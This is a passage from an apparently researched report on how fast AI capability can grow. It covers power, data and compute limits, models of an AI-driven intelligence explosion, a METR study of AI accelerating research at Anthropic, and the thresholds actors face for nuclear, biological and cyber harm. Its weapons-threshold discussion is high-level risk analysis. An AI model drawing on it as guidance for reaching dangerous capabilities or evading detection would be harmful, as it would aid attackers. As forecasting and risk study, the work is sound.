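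Power becomes a much harder limit after 2030. If compute kept growing fivefold a year and energy efficiency kept improving 1.28-fold a year, its average rate since 2010, the power needed for the largest training run would grow 3.9-fold a year. From 6 GW in 2030, it would reach the entire generating capacity of the United States within about four years. Compute growth must therefore slow by the mid-2030s unless efficiency improves far faster or the economy changes radically.

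### Training data

Larger models need more text. Under the *Chinchilla* scaling law, which DeepMind published in 2022, developers get the most from their compute by increasing the model and its data in proportion, with about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each of the model's parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. For N parameters and D tokens, this gives

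C = 6·N·D, with N = D/20, so C = 0.3·D²

Data needs therefore grow only with the square root of compute. When compute grows fivefold a year, data must grow about 2.2-fold.

The largest known datasets in 2024 held about 15 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI estimated that the searchable web contained about 500 trillion. Training on all of it would allow a run of about 8×10²⁸ operations, less than half the forecast size. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, developers would run out of text in about five years. Images and video might roughly triple the supply. Epoch's range for data spans more than a factor of 1,000, the widest of the four constraints, because nobody knows how much video helps a model to reason.

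Hartmann argued that even the rest of the internet would bring only small improvements, since models need exponentially more data for linear gains. He cited an estimate that high-quality text would run out in 2024. Models have kept improving well past that date, partly because developers also train them on data that models generate. A model attempts many mathematical or programming problems, a computer checks the answers, and the developer trains on the successful attempts. Epoch AI estimated that replacing human text with good machine-made data might roughly double the compute a model needs, but called this speculative. Training on checked answers works best where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, so scarce data may slow progress in fields such as business strategy or history long before it slows progress in programming.

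### How long a run can take

Developers can also get more compute from the same chips by training for longer. GPT-4 reportedly trained for about 100 days. Epoch AI doubts that runs will exceed a year, because better chips and methods would overtake a model before its training ended. Longer runs can therefore provide only roughly one more threefold increase in compute.

Communication delays would limit training only at a much larger scale. A model learns through a series of updates, each of which depends on the one before. If a run used data centres across the United States, joined by an 11,000 km loop of optical fibre, exchanging the results of one update would take at least 110 milliseconds. A 300-day run could then make about 240 million updates. At 60 million tokens per update, it could process about 1.4×10¹⁶ tokens, which by the formula above allows about 6×10³¹ operations, or 300 times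 the forecast run. Delays between chips inside a data centre set a limit of the same order of magnitude, which denser wiring or larger updates could raise.

### What slower compute growth would do to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate what a slowdown in compute would cost in capability. In their model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by an efficiency factor A, which rises as researchers find better methods:

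Y = F(A·C)

Researchers find those methods by running experiments, which use compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

A positive β means that each further percentage gain in efficiency takes more experiments than the last. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ/A^β. This rate can stay constant only if the top and the bottom grow equally fast, so A must grow λ/β times as fast as E. Better methods thus depend on compute too. Both the horizon and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and the model can match this only if F is a power law. It follows that

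growth rate of horizon = c × growth rate of compute

with a constant c. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

To test the power law, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same methods. Compute and horizon followed a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes, with some flattening at the top. The researchers consider this consistent with their theory but not decisive.

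They then applied the formula to OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, in which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success seven years later than the simple trend implies. More distant milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow years. If the flattening in the test is real, the delays would be longer, and a one-week horizon at 50% success would come seven years late instead of two.

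The formula also implies that if spending froze completely, compute would grow 1.49-fold a year instead of fivefold, about a quarter of the growth rate on a logarithmic scale. A horizon that had doubled every 7 months would then double every 28. Growth would still be exponential, so forecasting that compute will slow down is different from forecasting that AI will level off.

In the model, compute is the only input to research, and AI systems cannot speed up research without more of it. When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Kwa and colleagues expected a milder effect because developers would partly make up for scarce compute by investing more in algorithms.

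Results since 2025 are evidence against strict proportionality between growth in compute and growth in the time horizon. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's three hours, it would have reached a working week in about October 2027, but METR's results show it reaching that length in 2026. *METR Time Horizons* points out that the horizon's growth rate on a logarithmic scale had roughly doubled without a matching rise in the growth of compute. Either the constant of proportionality, c, has increased, or something other than total compute temporarily boosted the horizon.

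### Was reinforcement learning a one-off gain?

The boost may have come from reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning uses only 1% of training compute, a developer can increase it tenfold and raise the total by just 9%. If it uses half, the same increase makes the whole run 5.5 times as expensive. So a company that starts with little reinforcement learning can expand it a hundredfold in a couple of years at little extra cost, but only once. After that, reinforcement learning can grow no faster than total training compute.

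For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow back to one doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every 7 would still leave the horizon about ten times as long as it would have been, equal to two extra years of progress at the old pace.

Toby Ord makes a related argument about the compute models use to answer questions. He thinks much recent progress came from letting reasoning models work on each problem for longer. Developers can't keep extending that time forever, because every tenfold increase makes each answer about ten times as expensive, and at some point a person is cheaper. Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027.

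METR's 2026 results show no slowdown, which weakens the case for the earlier date but doesn't affect Ord's. One commenter on *METR Time Horizons* saw signs of the predicted pattern at 80% success, with a jump when reinforcement learning expanded and a return to the earlier slope after o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. That reading rests on only a few models. If the horizon still doubles every four months or less at the end of 2027, and spending on reinforcement learning has stopped growing faster than total compute, the one-off explanation will be hard to defend.

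### Physical limits

All these limits are economic or organisational, and enough money or time could move them, unlike the physical limit set by *Landauer's principle*. Under this principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least k·T·ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, or about 3×10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature.

An H100 performs about 2×10¹⁵ simple operations a second on 700 watts, or 3.5×10⁻¹³ joules per operation. If each operation has to erase a thousand bits, which is only a round guess, the chip uses about 120,000 times the minimum energy set by Landauer's limit. If efficiency improves 1.28-fold a year, closing that gap would take about 47 years. Silicon chips will probably run into practical obstacles such as heat and the size of atoms much sooner, but Landauer's limit itself doesn't affect forecasts for the next decade.

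Hartmann based his hardware argument on Moore's law, which he expected to end by about 2025. Shrinking transistors has become harder, but the performance per dollar of AI chips has still risen 49% a year since 2023. The gains came in spurts, as buyers moved to new generations of chips. Epoch AI also attributes 40–48% of the growth in training compute to the use of more chips, which depends on budgets.

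### Tasks that more intelligence cannot speed up

Hartmann's last two constraints, the time experiments take and the limits of prediction, would apply even to an AI with unlimited chips. Science depends on experiments, and a cell culture or a clinical trial takes the same time however clever its designer is. Programs could master chess and Go by playing against themselves because the rules of a game are a perfect simulation of it, but a simulation of the real world contains only what people already know. Small unknown differences in a complex system also grow into large ones, so Hartmann doubts that an AI a thousand times smarter than people could forecast much further ahead than they can.

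These points concern what AI can achieve in the world more than how capable it becomes. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* likewise forecasts that physical research will advance proportionally less than digital work by 2030. This gap matters for risk because an attacker can test an attack on a computer network at machine speed, using a copy of the target's software, while a new pathogen needs weeks or months of laboratory work. Unpredictability offers less protection than Hartmann suggests, because doing harm rarely requires a long-range forecast and defenders can't predict the attacker either.

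### How far better methods loosen the limits

The main reply to Hartmann is that each constraint limits only a particular method. Larsen argues that scaling laws describe how one kind of algorithm responds to compute and data, so they don't rule out a better one. People learn from far less text than language models do, which suggests that more efficient methods exist. Hartmann concedes that algorithms are his weakest argument and that it is puzzling how a brain manages on about 12 watts, but he adds that evolution may have done much of the brain's training in advance. He also expects the largest savings to come first, as they did with methods for sorting lists, where programmers found a huge improvement between 1956 and 1959 and only small ones since.

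AI algorithms have so far improved rapidly. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given time horizon by a factor of about 3.5 every year, though their 95% interval runs from 2 to 37. These savings ease several limits at once, because a run that needs less compute also needs fewer chips and less power. New methods have also eased individual constraints. Arithmetic with shorter numbers halves the energy per operation, and machine-checked problems replace some human text. Epoch AI reports in *AI scaling*, a list of its findings, that the world's capacity to run AI agents, accounting for memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

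Better methods may not fully replace compute, because researchers need compute to find them. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and only an expensive experiment can show whether it does. If Whitfill's team is right about this, a chip shortage would slow progress from both compute and better methods. If the main shortage is instead of good researchers, AI systems that can do their work might keep capability growing quickly even after spending levels off.

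## Can AI that speeds up AI research overcome diminishing returns?

AI companies already use their models to write code, analyse papers and generate training data. If better models speed up research, they help produce the next improvement sooner, which speeds up research again. The statistician I. J. Good described the extreme case in 1965. He argued that a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would also surpass them at designing machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion".

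Diminishing returns slow this loop. Bloom's team found that each doubling of chip density took more researchers than the last, and AI research may be getting harder in the same way. AI systems that take over the research will speed up progress only if they add research capacity faster than the remaining problems get harder.

### The growth equation

Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that economists often use for such loops:

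dA/dt = k·A^φ

Here A is the AI's capability, k sets the overall pace, and φ (phi) is the strength of the feedback. Each doubling of A multiplies the speed of progress by 2^φ. If φ is 0, the speed is constant and growth is linear. If φ is 1, the speed rises in proportion to capability and growth is exponential. Values in between give slower than exponential growth. At φ = 0.5, for instance, A grows with the square of time.

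When φ is above 1, the equation gives infinite capability within a finite time, which mathematicians call a *singularity*. Each doubling takes 2^(1−φ) times as long as the one before. If φ = 1.5 and the first doubling takes a year, the second takes eight and a half months and the third takes six. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 3.4 years.

Human population may have followed such a path for most of its history. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the past million years the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. That corresponds to φ = 2 and to the kind of curve von Foerster fitted. More people had more ideas, which improved technology, which in turn fed more people. This loop weakened once richer societies began having fewer children. An AI company does not face that particular problem, because it can turn better software into more AI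 workers by running more copies.

The value of φ depends on the scale used to measure A. If A grows exponentially, φ is 1, but the logarithm of A grows linearly, so on that scale φ is 0. The same AI progress can therefore appear to have strong feedback on one scale and none on another. Whether growth becomes infinite depends less on the scale, because if A becomes infinite, so does its logarithm.

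Many researchers avoid the problem by defining A as efficiency, the amount of work an AI does with a given amount of compute. If a new version does the same work with half the compute, A has doubled. Ord points out that this describes more an explosion of labour than of intelligence, because it yields more workers of the same quality. He treats it as something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves smarter.

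### What one doubling of research buys

If AI systems do all the research on AI software and a company's stock of chips stays fixed, each doubling of efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers. Whether the next doubling comes sooner depends on the *returns parameter*, r, which is the number of doublings in software capability produced by one doubling of cumulative research input.

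Each doubling of capability takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but the workforce has doubled in the meantime. The time it takes therefore changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

With r = 2, the next doubling needs 1.41 times as much research, but there are twice as many researchers, so it takes 0.71 times as long. With r = 0.5, it needs four times as much research and takes twice as long. In the growth equation, φ = 2 − 1/r, so r and φ both equal 1 when growth is exponential.

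The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient.

| r | φ | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 512 years |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.19 | 12 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 1.17 | 0.89 | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.71 | 1.7 years |

This is the slope in the sceptic's "curve of capability", applied to AI software. Every row has diminishing returns in the ordinary sense, because each doubling needs more research than the last. They outweigh the effect of the loop only when r is below 1.

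Even then, the handover to AI could cause a large burst of progress. Suppose r is 0.5 and automation at first makes research ten times as fast. The first doubling of software efficiency takes 18 days instead of six months, the second takes 36 days, and so on. The pace returns to normal after about five and a half months, by which time the software is ten times as efficient. At the old pace, its efficiency would not quite have doubled. A dangerous capability within that range would therefore arrive early, even without an explosion.

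### Eth and Davidson's case for r above 1

Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that r exceeds 1 in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. They ask whether, once AI can do every task in AI research and development, better software could make progress accelerate without more hardware. To estimate r, they compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown, using the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort.

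For the speed of improvement, they collect studies of how much less compute an AI needs to reach a fixed level of performance:

| Field | Time for efficiency to double |
|---|---|
| Image recognition, running a model | 15 months |
| Image recognition, training | 16 months |
| Language models, training | 8 months (95% interval 5 to 14) |
| Language models, running cost | 3.6 months |
| Translation, training | 4 and 6 months |
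| Go, training | 4 months |

Eth and Davidson give most weight to language models. They consider the eight-month figure too slow because it leaves out improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning. The 3.6-month figure is probably too fast, because falling hardware costs and profit margins also made models cheaper to run. They settle on about six months. Since they think research effort has probably grown more slowly than that, they conclude that r is likely above 1 and that progress would accelerate.

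Their measure leaves out new abilities, which they think may have contributed more to AI's usefulness than efficiency did, so r could be higher than efficiency data suggest. A broader survey of computer algorithms gives reason for more caution. For problems with very large datasets, nearly half of the types of algorithm hardly improved over several decades, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency in less than a year. AI software has been in the fast group so far, but that doesn't guarantee its future returns.

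The data are uncertain enough to allow both outcomes. If research effort doubled every ten months (an invented figure), the published interval for training language models would put r anywhere from 0.7 to 2. In the table above, a loop with r = 0.7 fades, while one with r = 2 completes ten doublings in under two years.

### Would fixed compute stop the loop?

AI researchers also need to run experiments, which require chips. Eth and Davidson recognise this as one of two major obstacles; the other is the months it takes to train each new model. They answer that better algorithms have historically reduced the computing power needed for both experiments and training runs, so the same chips could support more and more of them.

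The compute model of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker gives a much less explosive result, because its only research input is the compute used for experiments, E. If E stops growing, the number of AI researchers makes no difference, and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^β times as long as the last, where β measures how quickly research gets harder. Past trends roughly imply that β is about 1.2, assuming that experiment compute grew as fast as training compute, doubling about every five months, that efficiency doubled every six months, and that twice the experiments produced twice the progress. If experiment compute then stopped growing, a six-month doubling would be followed by one of 13 months and one of two and a half years.

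In this model, running experiments with less compute doesn't help AI-driven research overcome diminishing returns, because β already includes that saving. Better algorithms were reducing the compute each experiment needed throughout the period that the trend covers, yet total compute still had to grow fivefold a year to keep progress steady. Eth and Davidson's reply works only if research labour can partly replace compute, for example because a million careful AI researchers would choose better experiments and waste fewer runs on bugs.

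A compromise between the two models treats research input as a weighted product of labour and experiment compute, L^a·E^(1−a), where a is the weight on labour. If human research labour had doubled every year and the other trends were as above, a loop on fixed chips would accelerate only if a exceeded about 0.7. It is hard to estimate a from past records because companies expanded their staff and their computing at the same time.

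Even the weighted product may overstate the strength of the feedback loop, because it assumes that extra labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If some questions can be answered only by a large training run, additional researchers would still have to wait for the result.

In practice, chips would not stay fixed, and Eth and Davidson note that an explosion is more likely if hardware also improves. The fixed-chip case tests whether software progress could accelerate on its own. Even if it could not, software and hardware improving together could still produce fast growth.

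### The minimum length of a cycle

Ord's argument is based on the other obstacle, training time. The growth equation treats feedback as continuous, as though each small improvement immediately helped to produce the next. But a company has to design a model, train it and put it to work before the model can contribute to its successor. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the *generation time*.

If capability grows continuously at a rate proportional to its square (φ = 2), with a starting value of 1 and k = 1 per year, it reaches infinity after one year. If growth instead happens in year-long cycles, each adding the square of current capability, the values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then over 3 million. This is faster than any exponential, but capability stays finite on every date because only a finite number of cycles fit into any period and each adds a finite amount.

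The same holds whenever the generation time has a minimum, however short. For a singularity, cycles must shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on meet this condition because they add up to two years, but the sum of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on grows without limit. If the condition is met, even a gain of one point per cycle is enough to reach infinity.

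Ray Solomonoff's toy model from 1985 meets this condition. In it, AI systems do the research that doubles computing speed, and each doubling makes those systems work twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. Adding diminishing returns at the rate seen in chips, where density doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort, makes each doubling take 57% as long as the last instead of 50%. Speed still becomes infinite, after 4.7 years. The time it takes to bring faster chips into production does far more to stop the process than diminishing returns do.

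Ord estimates that generation times range from seconds for the software around a model to months for a better training process and decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology. The shortest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the slower parts change as well.

He thinks the following path is quite plausible. Capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the research cycle shortens and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the cycle can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before, until capability nears some ceiling and levels off.

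Suppose that each cycle doubles capability, that the first takes six months, and that each later cycle is 10% shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. It takes 17 cycles, or just over four years, to reach that minimum. From then on, capability grows about 4,000-fold a year.

So Ord's argument makes a literal singularity less likely, but it doesn't make the loop safe, as he says himself. If AI sped up research tenfold and changed nothing else about the curve, the world would face a decade of progress every year.

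His argument also doesn't refute Eth and Davidson's main claim, because they expect growth to accelerate but don't suggest that cycles could shorten for ever. They suggest that companies could use better algorithms to shorten training, but a company can't use the same efficiency gain both to shorten training and to improve the model. A 16-fold improvement in efficiency could cut a 100-day training run to about six days without improving the model, or produce a much better model that still takes 100 days to train.

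### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on how strong the loop is today comes from a study METR published on 5 November 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. It reviewed results for unreleased models, training compute, staffing and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

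The main result was the 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's version of the ECI (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that the past year's benchmark progress matched that of the two years from October 2023. Because the ECI is logarithmic, a doubling of its slope means a faster rate of exponential growth. A single change of slope could be the start of continuing acceleration or a move from one steady rate to another.

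METR's researchers thought the plausible range was wider than the statistical interval, and would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Lorica reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Some acceleration at Anthropic therefore looks fairly certain, but its size is unclear.

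METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though Infobae stresses that METR considered this figure uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and AI's share has grown since. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2, and the current pace would be about 1.6 times that.

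Employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

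METR's headline result doesn't determine r, because it is compatible with research labour having either a small or a large effect on the pace of progress. If AI had really multiplied research labour by 12 and progress had sped up only 1.6-fold, each doubling of labour would have raised the pace by just 14%, and compute, training time or something else would be holding research back severely. If AI had only doubled research labour, the same 1.6-fold speed-up would mean that labour matters a great deal.

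People also still direct the work. Anthropic staff told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant, though there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. Zvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by year's end.

The effect of partial automation can be a poor guide to the effect of full automation. Suppose a project consists of equally long steps done in sequence, and AI completes its share instantly. If AI does half the steps, the project takes half as long. At 90% it takes a tenth as long, and at 99% a hundredth. Most of the speed-up therefore comes from automating the last few steps, which may also be the hardest to automate. We would expect a modest speed-up today whether automation is on its way to completion or will stall at half.

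### How far outsiders can trust the result

Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's full report, which is about 100 pages long. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Anthropic also denied a few requests for data.

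The removed material might not have settled the question. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other work.

However, METR does not seem to have set out to find this result. Zvi says that its team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic estimated 1.7 times in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR got a higher figure because it could include newer, unreleased models.

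Two further judgements by METR suggest that public information lags behind AI progress. METR said Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates" the acceleration then under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

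### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

A company can use AI to double its pace of progress and still depend on ever more chips and staff. Naam estimates that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to produce an intelligence explosion. Both his estimate and METR's can be right, because METR measured how much faster progress has become, while an explosion requires progress that keeps accelerating on its own.

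A rough calculation with the compute model shows that AI would have to speed up research much more than it has so far to overcome diminishing returns on its own. In the model, training compute grew fivefold a year, just enough to offset research getting harder and keep the pace of progress steady. METR concluded that compute growth had not sped up, so the usual fivefold growth continued during the acceleration. Without that growth, AI would have to multiply research input fivefold every year to keep the pace steady. METR's tentative figures imply that AI has raised the pace about 1.6-fold, mostly over one year. Measured in doublings, AI's effect would have to be 3.4 times as strong.

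The answer depends on the assumptions. If doubling the number of experiments increases progress by only 41%, the feedback needs to be 1.7 times as strong. Growth in human staff, which the calculation leaves out, would raise the requirement. Naam's figure is higher than either result, but by all three estimates, today's loop is too weak to replace rising inputs. The shortfall may shrink if AI's contribution continues to grow as METR observed.

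### Disagreements about data and about the model

Some of these disputes are about facts that companies could publish. Anthropic knows how much compute its experiments use and how many people work on them, and it could let more outsiders check how much of its speed-up came from AI. Better records would also narrow the estimates of how fast software efficiency improves. Eth and Davidson's estimate of r, METR's figure of 1.9 and Naam's multiple all depend on such numbers.

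Researchers disagree about whether AI could overcome diminishing returns with fixed compute mainly because they model research differently. Eth and Davidson count people as the research input, and the history of progress then puts the loop above the threshold. Whitfill's team counts experiments, and the same history puts it below. More years of ordinary growth would do little to settle the question while staff and compute keep growing together. A company could learn more by giving some teams far more AI labour but no extra compute, then measuring how much faster they progress.

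Ord's more basic objection to the simple growth equation is that no finite stretch of data can confirm or rule out a singularity without an assumption about the shape of the curve. He imagines a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If that pattern continued, the measure would stay finite on every date, even though it seems to be heading towards infinity. Similarly, a value of r above 1 measured today would be evidence that progress can accelerate now, but weaker evidence about what happens ten doublings later, when the easiest improvements have been made and the training cycle may be as short as possible.

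## What does it take to gain a dangerous capability, and how fast does that threshold fall?

Faster AI research would produce the first dangerous AI system sooner, but at first only its developer would have it. How soon others could do the same harm depends on the entry threshold, which has six parts: money, controlled material, equipment, written knowledge, hands-on skill and secrecy. Secrecy is included because the police can stop an attacker they discover before the work is finished.

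### The scarcest part

An actor needs all six parts, so the hardest one to get sets the threshold. Suppose 1,000 groups want a certain weapon. Of these, 600 can raise the money, 300 can master the theory and 4 can obtain the material, so at most 4 can build it. If an AI tutor teaches the theory to all 1,000, the maximum is still 4. If instead the material becomes easy to get, the maximum rises to 300.

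The material for a nuclear weapon is harder to get than a design. The Manhattan Project spent more than four-fifths of its money on the plants that made enriched uranium and plutonium, and only about 4% on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. In the 1960s, a US weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from published sources, and their design was judged credible. The theory has become easier to find since then, yet only nine states have nuclear weapons.

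Biological weapons depend more on hands-on skill, which people learn by practice and rarely write down. A surgeon can't learn to operate from a textbook, and much laboratory work is similar. Money can buy skill and equipment, but each recruit or purchase gives the authorities another chance to notice, so the need for secrecy makes both harder to get.

| | Nuclear weapon | Biological weapon | Cyberattack | Training a frontier AI model | Running an existing AI model |
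|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Billions of dollars | Moderate | From almost nothing to millions | Hundreds of millions of dollars or more | From cents to thousands of dollars |
| Controlled material | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Some pathogens | None | Advanced chips, under export controls | Usually none |
| Equipment | Large special plants | Mostly ordinary laboratory equipment | Ordinary computers | A giant data centre | A web account or rented computer |
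| Written knowledge | Principles public, many details secret | Largely public | Largely public, except undiscovered flaws | Partly public, best methods secret | Public |
| Hands-on skill | Large expert teams | High | From low to very high | A small pool of engineers | Low |
| Secrecy | Hard | Easier | Easy until the attack | Hard at this scale | Easy |
| Usually scarcest | Material | Hands-on skill | Skill | Money and chips | Permission to use the model, or a copy of it |

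These entries are rough. The cyberattack column, for example, covers both a teenager who buys a hacking tool and an intelligence agency that prepares for years.

AI lowers some parts of the threshold much more than others. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models first matched PhD-level experts on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and now do up to 60% better. This mostly makes knowledge easier to get, and knowledge was seldom the scarcest requirement. Models also increasingly offer live help during laboratory work, which might replace some hands-on skill, but only trials with real novices can show how much.

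In cybersecurity, AI can directly supply the scarcest requirement, expertise. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete tasks that typically require over ten years of human experience. Software also spreads expertise, because once someone has automated an attack, others only have to run the program.

### Cheaper for newcomers, better for leaders

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how falling computing costs affect who can train an AI model. They treat training as two conversions. A developer turns an investment of i dollars into an amount of compute b, and then turns the compute into performance p:

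b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i))

Better chips improve f_h and better methods improve f_a. As both improve, the same performance costs less, which Pilz and his co-authors call the *access effect*. The same budget also buys more performance, which they call the *performance effect*.

Falling training costs illustrate the access effect. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program that classified 93% of the images in a standard test correctly. By 2021 it cost $5, so the cost had fallen by a factor of nearly four each year. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took at least $4.6 million of computing, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

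Part of the saving comes from hardware. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did in 2016 but does roughly 200 times the work, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much. Methods have improved faster. Together, the yearly gains from chips (1.49-fold) and from methods (3.5-fold, on the estimate by Whitfill and colleagues) cut the cost of repeating a given training run 5.2-fold a year, while the cost of a frontier run rises about 3.5-fold. For a run that costs $1 billion today, these rates give:

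| | Today | In 1 year | In 2 years | In 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a frontier run | $1 billion | $3.5 billion | $12 billion | $43 billion |
| Cost of matching today's run | $1 billion | $190 million | $37 million | $7 million |

The cost of reaching the frontier can therefore rise even as earlier frontier capabilities become cheap, because the leading developers get the same cheaper computing as everyone else and also spend more each year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

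The second row is uncertain because the gain from better methods could be as low as twofold a year, and matching today's run would then still cost about $38 million after three years. Both rows leave out the cost of failed experiments and salaries. Pilz and colleagues stress that large training runs need talented engineers, so a newcomer with enough money for the chips may still fail.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities will most likely appear first in the models of the largest investors and then spread to others. Like Fogelson and colleagues, they expect smaller developers to catch up where performance has a ceiling. They give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s.

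The same two effects apply to running a model. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that reasoning models do better the more a user spends on letting them think, while any fixed level of performance quickly gets cheaper. A rich user can therefore get results today that a poor user will be able to afford only later, and an evaluator with a small budget may miss those results.

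### The price of a fixed benchmark score

Few people need to train a model, since they can pay to use an existing one. Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), an Epoch AI report, measures how fast the price of using a model has fallen. It tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on each of five benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that price has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year.

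At the end of January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, an exam in PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, achieved the same score for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*).

That is a fall of more than 80-fold a year, far above the average, because prices drop fastest for scores that models have only just reached. Roodman and Bye find that prices fall 66% a quarter at first (75-fold a year) and 32% a quarter two years later (4.7-fold a year). They suggest that companies can charge extra for a new capability until competitors match it. The pace also varies by subject, from 7–10-fold a year for games to 16–19-fold for mathematics.

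Other estimates also show rapid falls, though at different rates. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, based on the price per token, found falls of 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

Benchmark scores measure capability imperfectly. Hindustan Times reports that the Epoch researchers warn of "benchmark-maxxing", in which developers tune models to do well on popular tests. A cheap new model with more practice at science exams could match the score of an expensive old one that is still better at other work. The researchers don't think benchmark-maxxing can explain the whole fall.

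The price a user pays can also differ from the cost of providing the service. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, objected that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so some of the fall in price may be subsidy. An attacker benefits equally whether a lower price comes from a subsidy or from cheaper chips, but the subsidy can end.

The report's claim that the price of AI has fallen faster than the prices of DNA sequencing, batteries or electricity matters less for the threshold and is less well supported. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that the computing data end in 2001 and the electricity data in 1973, while the AI figures from before 2023 rely partly on extrapolation.

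### The price of finished work

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower decline. It combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores, covering January 2025 to July 2026. The price per token of the same models fell by only about 7% a year. Providers rarely made an existing model much cheaper, and most of the improvement came from better new models.

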